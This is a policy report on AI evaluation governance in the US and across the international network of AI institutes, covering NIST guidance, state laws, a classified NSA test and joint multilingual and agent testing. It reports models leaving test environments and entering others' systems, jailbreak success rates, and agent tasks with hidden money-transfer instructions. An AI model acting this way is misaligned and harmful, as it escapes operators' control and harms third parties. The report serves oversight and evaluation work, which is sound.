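Some countries will probably work with both sides. In September 2026 Singapore was considering an invitation to join the China-led group. It also proposed the ISO/IEC project on testing generative AI and belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which China has not joined. Ramos cites a Reuters report that the US State Department was preparing a letter urging its partners to pick a side. If the US insists, countries may find it harder to belong to both groups, even where the technical standards are compatible.

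## United States: NIST guidance, state laws and classified tests

The United States has no equivalent of the Chinese document that tells chatbot developers how many questions their models will face and what score they need. It has voluntary guidance from NIST (the federal standards agency), safety laws in three states, a classified federal test of hacking ability, and promises that six companies made at the White House in September 2026. Congress has not passed a law that combines them.

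### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that the centre works through voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on national security risks.

CAISI released a first draft of its main guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is voluntary guidance for technical staff at developers, at companies that deploy AI and at outside evaluators. It covers automated benchmarks, which software runs and scores.

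The draft first covers defining the aim of an evaluation and choosing a benchmark to match. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network would learn little from a quiz on hacking terms. The draft then covers setting up and running the test, where small choices can change the score a great deal. A model that solves each task in 10 per cent of its attempts scores 10 per cent if it gets one attempt per task, but about 65 per cent if it gets ten and needs to succeed only once.

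The last part covers analysing and reporting results. A model that solves 120 of 200 tasks scores 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so another model that scores 65 per cent may not be better. In February, CAISI followed the draft with *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report on statistical methods for such comparisons.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged CAISI to pay more attention to the reliability of agents. An average score of 80 per cent on booking flights doesn't show whether an agent always succeeds with the same 80 bookings out of 100 or fails at any booking one time in five. In the second case, the agent has only a 33 per cent chance of getting five bookings right in a row.

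The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a text from the international network of AI institutes, already refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2 for more detail on testing agents. This international influence fits the White House's *Action Plan*, which calls for driving the adoption of American AI standards throughout the world.

But CAISI is small and unsettled. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear political pressure could change or suppress the centre's findings, while others think being closer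 to the president could bring it more money.

The centre has also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular models, though it still publishes guidance on evaluation methods. On 24 November NIST invited comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February as the deadline. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI has therefore become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

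### Incidents involving agents

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, its actions count as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident.

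Under the practices, organisations should give agents as little access as possible, run them on systems that are discarded afterwards, and have a way to stop them quickly. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security settings. This is sensible advice for containing an agent, but it doesn't include a way to score one. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on a task like booking a flight. A test that checks only the final booking can miss a serious mistake the agent made earlier in the task.

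The federal definition also covers events that state law may not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models left a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. These look like control incidents under the federal definition. Under the Illinois law on frontier AI, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, and deception that subverts a developer's controls can count only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A company could therefore record an incident under the federal practices and have no duty to report it to Illinois.

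### Three state laws

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York passed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two. All three cover models above the same compute threshold, and Mondaq (2026) finds their main duties similar enough for a developer to run a single compliance programme.

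A large developer must publish a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws. CSIS sees a similar approach in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, so state rules are less fragmented so far than the number of separate laws would suggest.

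The laws refer to technical standards only loosely. As passed by the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to describe its approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it does not name any. A developer could choose ISO/IEC 42001 for management and NIST AI 800-2 for benchmarks, or other standards, but following them would not give it the legal presumption of conformity that a cited European standard provides.

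### Illinois's audit rule

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

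The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but frontier AI auditors don't. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem with OpenAI's proposed federal framework, whose audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods and metrics that do not yet exist.

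Suppose a developer commits in its framework to holding back any model that helps a novice complete more than half the steps in making a dangerous pathogen. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the test and acted on the result. But the law does not specify whether the auditor should repeat the test, how many records to sample, or how large a departure from the framework would count as "material", so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The law also leaves the developer to decide whether half the steps is a safe limit, because the audit covers only compliance with the framework.

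ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for firms that certify AI management systems, could supply some of the missing rules on competence and procedure, but it does not cover tests for dangerous abilities. SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, usually takes about three years to write a standard, so a new international one is unlikely to be ready by January 2028. Without one, the first auditors' methods may become accepted practice, which would give the developers that hire them early influence over it.

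Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September, one setting standards for the organisations that employ evaluators and the other creating a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a panel of experts whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate audit. If it does, auditors in Illinois could adopt those standards.

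Under the Senate's text, Illinois can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state's own rules. To qualify, the federal document must require outside audits at least as strict as Illinois's own, or substantially equivalent to them. NIST's voluntary guidance would not qualify because it doesn't require audits.

### The classified test

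The federal government took a different approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

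Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they may help choose which partners get it early. The order describes these steps as voluntary and says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the start of August.

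State laws therefore define "frontier model" by training compute, while the order defines it by hacking ability. Only the state laws would cover a large model that is poor at hacking, even if it could provide extensive information about pathogens, and only the order might cover a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking.

There are good reasons to keep the test secret. A useful test of hacking might include unfixed software flaws, and publishing it would reveal those flaws to criminals and foreign governments. Publication would also show which attacks the NSA considers difficult. Developers could train a model on published tasks, either deliberately or by accidentally collecting them from the internet, and get a score that poorly reflects what the model can do. They could also design a model to score just below a published limit, much as Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just below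 the limits in American export controls.

But secrecy makes the results hard to compare. If the NSA counts one company's model as covered in September but not another's in November, an outsider cannot tell whether the second model was weaker or the test had changed. Academic researchers cannot repeat the test or check whether it measures what the NSA thinks it does. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* calls the use of classified benchmarks a notable shift from public discussion of AI safety to national security assessment.

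Appeals are difficult too. A developer that thinks the NSA has overrated its model would need to know which tasks the model completed and how the agency scored them, but the order lets the government decide what to share. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the United States. This may not matter much if the programme is truly voluntary, because a developer that disagrees can decline to take part.

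Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by the former White House staff member Dean Ball, disputes that the testing is voluntary. Ball wrote in June that the order had created a licensing system in practice, because the administration had already cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model and had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. He said nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. The order disclaims any licensing, and neither restriction came from a power in it. But a developer that has seen the government restrict two leading models has a strong reason to accept a "voluntary" test, so the lack of an appeal matters a great deal.

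Foreign governments have a similar problem, so the US can't easily export a classified standard. A European regulator told only that a model was "covered" would not know how the NSA had tested it, and the European code of practice calls for evaluation results that others can reproduce. Close allies might see the classified details through intelligence channels, but they could not publish them to justify their own decisions.

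Some of these problems are avoidable. The NSA could keep its tasks secret but publish the types of attack it tests, the number of attempts a model gets, the scoring method and perhaps the threshold. NIST has already tried something similar. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a programme launched in July that evaluates models on data that NIST keeps from developers. If the NSA published the threshold, companies would still know what score to stay below, but they would have trouble aiming just below it without seeing the tasks.

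### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" check that the monitoring works. A committee of the company's board will receive the reports.

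The accord has no legal force. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already doing some of what they promised. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, which would make them a small consortium writing rules for its own members.

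CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the companies and the administration set on 3 December.

| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards in place and aimed to have a board committee review compliance |

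The auditors are therefore due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably check. The earlier date could help if the auditors advise the companies on the standards, but an auditor who helps design a control is in a poor position to judge it later. The standards are also "internal", so the six companies may each write their own. An auditor could then find that two companies had met their standards even though one company's were much weaker.

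### Licensed and registered evaluators

Several proposals in Congress would give outside evaluators a legal role. Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would have them review each large developer and its models regularly. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome of the review, according to CNA. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the department. Only a federal judge could then halt the model, at the department's request.

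Registration is weaker than licensing because a registered evaluator need not have passed any test of competence or independence. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" overall but thought licensing was the bare minimum. Bullock argued that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

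The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill introduced in July, does include licensing. According to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the Commerce Department would license evaluators and set their qualifications. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate, which goes further than Illinois's check on whether the developer followed the law.

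On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published five principles for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and that the government could block a model's training or use in some circumstances. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) adds that evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". Amodei also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, whereas the October draft would have overridden some state laws.

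| Scheme | Who approves the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company chooses | The company | Whether its controls work |
| Illinois law | No licence; auditor must be competent | The developer, whatever the result | Whether the developer complied |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registration with Commerce | The developer, whatever the result | The developer and its models |
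| FRONTIER Act | Licence from Commerce | The developer hires the evaluator | Whether the safety framework is adequate |
| Amodei's November principles | Licence, unless an agency runs the test | Not specified in InfoCom's account | Risks from release and internal use |

Banning payment by result removes the crudest incentive to please a developer, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

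Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Anthropic has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, but no law requires this and Anthropic could withdraw it. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

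### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who opposed Anthropic's proposed compute threshold, has accused the company since October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he called a proposed testing body for frontier models a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead. The charge is that Anthropic can withstand a delay that its smaller competitors cannot.

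Supporters of testing can reply that the same rules would bind Anthropic. It would have to pay evaluators, admit them to its offices and risk having a model blocked. Some of Amodei's proposals are also stricter than the company's current practice. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period, while he suggests a legal minimum four to six times as long. The October draft and the FRONTIER Act both reserve their heaviest duties for large companies.

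This reply is only partly convincing, because the same rule can burden some companies more than others. If an evaluation cost $20 million a year, it would take up 4 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.1 per cent at one that earns $20 billion. Anthropic also already has evaluators on site, so complying with a law that required them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has none. Anthropic could therefore benefit from a rule that it also has to obey, though this doesn't show that the requirement is a bad one.

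Other critics say Anthropic's proposal is too weak. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted by thezvi, argued that the October draft would make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Cimino replied that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, and said the company would revise its language on state laws. A company can capture a rule by making it too weak to restrain anyone or too expensive for competitors. The two criticisms could both be right, since they concern different parts of the proposal, the burden on small firms and the power to stop a model.

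The number of evaluators would largely determine whether Sacks's queue forms. If four licensed firms each took two months per model and tested one at a time, they could handle 24 models a year. With 30 models to test, six would be waiting at the end of the first year, and a new arrival would wait another three months. With 15 models, there would be little or no queue. The FRONTIER Act asks Congress's auditors to review the evaluator market's capacity, barriers to entry and independence every year. These reviews would reveal a shortage but not prevent one. A legal deadline for each evaluation would protect developers better.

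The choice of evaluator matters as much as the licence. If the Commerce Department collected a fee from every covered developer and assigned evaluators itself, firms would not win more work by being lenient or lose it by being strict. The department would need enough technical staff to judge the evaluators and would have to resist political pressure. A fee that rose with revenue would reduce the burden on smaller companies.

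The test criteria could also favour particular companies. Sacks has said Anthropic is lobbying against Chinese competitors that release models for anyone to download. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei denied this and wants the same mandatory tests for open and closed models. But a developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release, which is much harder once users have downloaded copies. A test that gave full credit for monitoring customers would favour companies like Anthropic, while one that ignored such safeguards would overstate the risk of closed models. Publishing the scoring rules in advance, and giving a developer written reasons and a quick appeal when its model fails, would let others see whether the test was measuring the model's danger or how its developer does business.

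## Joint testing by national AI institutes

A developer that sells one model in many countries would like a single safety test to count in all of them. That requires government testers in different countries to get similar results from the same model. Since 2024, a group of these testers has been checking whether their results are similar.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, each represented by an AI safety institute or a similar public body. China is not a member.

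The network took its present name in December 2025, when the UK also became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. It lists the same ten members and no new powers. The new name fits the members' earlier work, since all three of their published exercises were mainly about methods. But NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists more political aims for American participation, including reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence", which make an invitation to China unlikely.

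| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests | Agents: fraud, data leaks and hacking |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two for fraud and leaks, two for hacking |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language, 119 hacking tasks |
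| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | One judge model, and people | Two judge models and people; for hacking, whether the agent solved the task |

### How two honest laboratories can disagree

For the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes chose benchmarks that were already easy for strong models, because they wanted to compare their own methods. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three gave the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent and the American score was 96.4 per cent, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

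The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. If the software accepts only "1200", it marks a correct answer written as "$1,200" wrong. If the length limit cuts the model off partway through its reasoning, there is no final answer to extract.

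After Singapore fixed its setup, its score rose to 96.2. About 63 more of every 1,000 answers now counted as correct, although the model's arithmetic had not improved. If a law had applied to models scoring above 95 per cent, Singapore would at first have reported that it did not cover this model, while the US would have reported that it did. A regulator who saw only the two scores could not have told which was right.

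| Institute | Maths (GSM8K), % correct | Reading (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | Method for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The gap was wider on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the given text cannot answer, to see whether a model invents something. The American team scored more than nine points above the British team on F1, which combines how much of the right answer the model gives with how little it adds. The gap arose because the American team had spent extra time improving its instructions for this benchmark, not because either team had made a mistake. The American result is closer to what an expert could get from the model, while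 the British result is closer to what a casual user would get. Sharing code can explain such a gap, but to close it the laboratories have to agree on which of the two they want to measure. For a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, the higher figure is usually the relevant one, since a determined attacker would also work on the instructions.

The third benchmark, MMMLU, covered fourteen languages, and only the US ran it. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the US testers gave it worked examples in English whatever the language of the question, so part of the gap may have come from how they ran the test.

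### Ten languages and an automated judge

Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether models still refuse harmful requests in languages other than English. (The UK led a separate strand on cybersecurity.) The full set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were "jailbreaks", which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, though some languages got only part of the set, such as Cantonese with 148.

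*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average across the languages, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and they did worst on jailbreaks. In Japan's own runs, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English, so a Japanese regulator who relied on an English test of that model would have badly underestimated the problem.

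Translation can also change what a prompt tests. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, and the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the answers could not infringe it. In a French test, a model that was supposed to avoid discussing space travel had to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed Moon landing. It wrongly decoded the text as a question about the world's largest country, and its answer counted as acceptable, though a more capable model might have decoded the question correctly and failed.

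A third model, the "judge", scored every answer, and people then checked the scores. They disagreed with the judge on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates for Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15 per cent). Japan published a fuller breakdown for 400 of its prompts. For one model, people found 81 unacceptable answers, and the judge flagged 41 of them. A laboratory that used only the judge would have reported that about 90 per cent of the answers were acceptable, compared with about 80 per cent under human review. The judge's most common mistake was to pass an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

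Human annotators also judged similar answers differently. The English and French answers to one question about disabling copyright protection were similar, but only the French annotator thought the answer gave enough detail to be usable. However, more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote.

### Testing agents

Nine members took part in the third exercise, in July 2025. The United States did not, although the hacking strand used a version of one benchmark built by CAISI, the American centre.

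Singapore led the strand on fraud and data leaks. Each agent had simulated tools, such as email or banking functions. Some tasks were openly harmful, like finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap. For example, an agent might have to post a file of tweets, one of which included a password, or read a web page with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else.

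In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that Model A passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller Model B about 23 per cent. Some pass rates in the earlier chatbot exercise had reached about 99 per cent, and they take the gap as a tentative sign that agents are harder to make safe. The scoring makes this comparison difficult. An agent failed if it refused an innocent task or, in some of these tasks, if it could not work the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks ended in such breakdowns. Model B's score therefore does not mean that it did something harmful 77 per cent of the time. With 156 tasks and a single run, a score of 46 per cent also has a margin of error of about 8 points.

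Translating the tests was harder for agents than for chatbots because the agents' tools were computer code. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the agent would look weaker in that language. The agents also sometimes detected that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, but it described the task as an exercise, so the test doesn't show whether it would have refused in real life.

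This time there were two judge models. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. These rates are well above those of the second exercise, perhaps because an agent's chain of actions is harder to judge than a single answer. A change of procedure may also have contributed, because in February the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have influenced their own, and in July they could not.

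The UK led the hacking strand. With Australia and the EU's AI Office, it ran two openly available models on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from the InterCode benchmark. The agents got ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers then varied one setting at a time.

| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Different benchmark | Largest effect; Cybench was much harder |
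| Reworded instructions | Not significant |
| One tool removed | Not significant |
| Token limit doubled | Almost none |
| Higher temperature (more random output) | One model did worse |

In the pilot, by contrast, different instructions had moved a score by nine points. The two models in this exercise solved very few Cybench tasks under any settings, so there was little for a better setup to improve. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that a low token limit could lead testers to underestimate more capable models. Today's models are far more capable than these two, so the finding that settings hardly matter is unlikely to hold for them.

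How testers count attempts could greatly affect even the weaker models' scores. On InterCode, one of these models solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, so a score based on its best attempts would be much higher than its average.

The two official accounts of this exercise differ on which model was affected by higher temperature. Seah and colleagues report that it hurt Model E and left Model F almost unaffected, and they attribute the difference to other settings that limited the randomness of Model F's output. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models, probably because someone swapped the labels.

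### From consensus to a best-practice document

In February 2026 the Network published the points its members agreed on. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. Evaluators should also check transcripts for errors, report each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Finally, they should choose between testing a model at its best and testing it in ordinary use, and take account of different languages and cultures.

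Few scientists would dispute these sensible principles. The open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* are closer to what a regulator needs to know. The members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole product and not just the model inside it.

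Three members have since published their own answers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive material such as data on biological weapons or successful jailbreaks. France suggests starting with quick tests and going deeper only if the results could change a decision. Singapore's paper is about testing complete systems in realistic conditions. The Network has not adopted these institutes' views as common rules.

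In July 2026, when members met in Seoul, the Network completed its first guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it takes them through the work in order:

1. Decide on the purpose of the evaluation and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose benchmarks that measure it, and check their quality and difficulty.
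3. Design the procedure, and experiment with prompts and settings to bring out the model's abilities.
4. Write the code and label each version.
5. Start with small runs, then do the full one and keep complete logs.
6. Look for bugs, cheating and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

Several of the recommendations address problems that arose in the joint exercises. For instance, evaluators should check a judge model against human verdicts on a representative sample and record any limits on the model's output. They should also note which company's servers ran the model, because two providers can offer the same model with different abilities.

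Evaluators should not tune their prompts on the questions they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests setting aside a handful of questions for exploration, using 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and keeping 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. This split works well for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but one as small as Cybench would have only 8 to 12 tasks left for the final test, and solving one more would raise the score by at least 8 points. An evaluator with a small benchmark would therefore have to depart from these percentages or find more tasks.

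The document does not cover red teaming, agents, or propensities (what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do). It also leaves out studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. Several of these subjects are among those that worry governments most. A regulator could use the document to check that a laboratory had measured a model's knowledge of biology properly, but not to decide whether the score indicated danger. Members plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

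The document repeatedly refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2, the American draft guidance on benchmarks, for more detail, and it draws on that draft for its three principles of test design. NIST says the February consensus also reflects much of CAISI's work. The US therefore has considerable influence over the Network's methods, and NIST can revise its guidance without a vote by the other nine members. But this doesn't amount to capture, because the document also relies on British guidance and software and on a Singaporean testing guide, and advice to separate the questions used for tuning from those used in the final test gives American companies no obvious advantage.

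### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Each institute's influence also depends on what it did in the exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record each member's role in every exercise it joined, giving 29 entries. Seven are blank because the report on the pilot names only the three institutes that led it. In the other 22, Singapore and the UK each have a known role in all three exercises, and every other member has a known role in two. The table counts the exercises in which each institute did each type of work.

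| Institute | Led | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, UK | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Australia | None | 2 | 2 |
| France | None | 2 | 1 |
| Japan, US | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| South Korea | None | 1 | 1 |
| Kenya | None | 1 | None |
| EU AI Office | None | None | 1 |
| Canada | None | None | None |

Every institute that led an exercise, or a strand of one, also ran models in it. In the second exercise, staff from Kenya's institute checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools for those tasks. They are co-authors of both reports. But Singapore ran the new tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own framework. Of the four institutes that helped design the third exercise without leading any part of it, only Kenya's is not recorded as having run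 a model.

Adan and colleagues call this participation without control. Kenya could add local risks to the test, but it did not decide what counted as a pass, and there is no record that it could have repeated the test on a newer model. Taking part in the exercise would not by itself let Kenya's government find out whether an update had made a chatbot more useful to fraudsters. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to models and lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring.

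The records cannot show whether Kenya wanted a larger role. There is no record of Canada, a rich country, running models either, and both countries may have agreed to a division of labour. There is also a good technical reason to have one institute run all the tests, since the pilot had shown how easily three separate setups produce different scores.

Adan and colleagues also observe that the judge models did worst on the languages of participants with the least control, but this pattern is weaker than it looks. In the second exercise the judge was least reliable for Japanese, although Japan helped lead that exercise, while Kiswahili was among the four languages with the least disagreement. No Indian institute represented Telugu or Hindi, but models also have less text to learn from in some languages, which could explain poor results regardless of who runs the test.

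### How far the members have converged

The members now largely agree on how to plan, document and check an automated test. They have not agreed on which tests to run or what score should cause concern, and the best-practice document does not commit any of them to accept another's result. Two laboratories could follow the document and still repeat the nine-point gap on the reading test, because it lets evaluators choose prompts to suit their purpose. They would, however, have to record what they did, so a third party could see where the gap came from, which is the least that mutual recognition would require.

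The later exercises provide less evidence than the pilot about whether laboratories can reproduce one another's results. Singapore ran the main tests in both multilingual studies, which kept conditions consistent but meant that most members never tried to reproduce the scores independently. Australia and Japan did run their own versions in February 2025. In a stronger test, several institutes would receive the same model and written instructions, work without consulting one another, and publish how far apart their first results were.

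Agreement on methods is also of limited use to an institute that cannot get access to the model. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from outside testers until US authorities considered them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. This affected Britain's institute, which coordinates the Network and is the best funded of its kind. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* describes the instruction as a request and reports that the administration had dropped it by 11 October. Britain's AI minister, asked whether the new arrangement would last, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome was. If Britain's institute can lose access in this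 way, smaller members have even less assurance of getting it.

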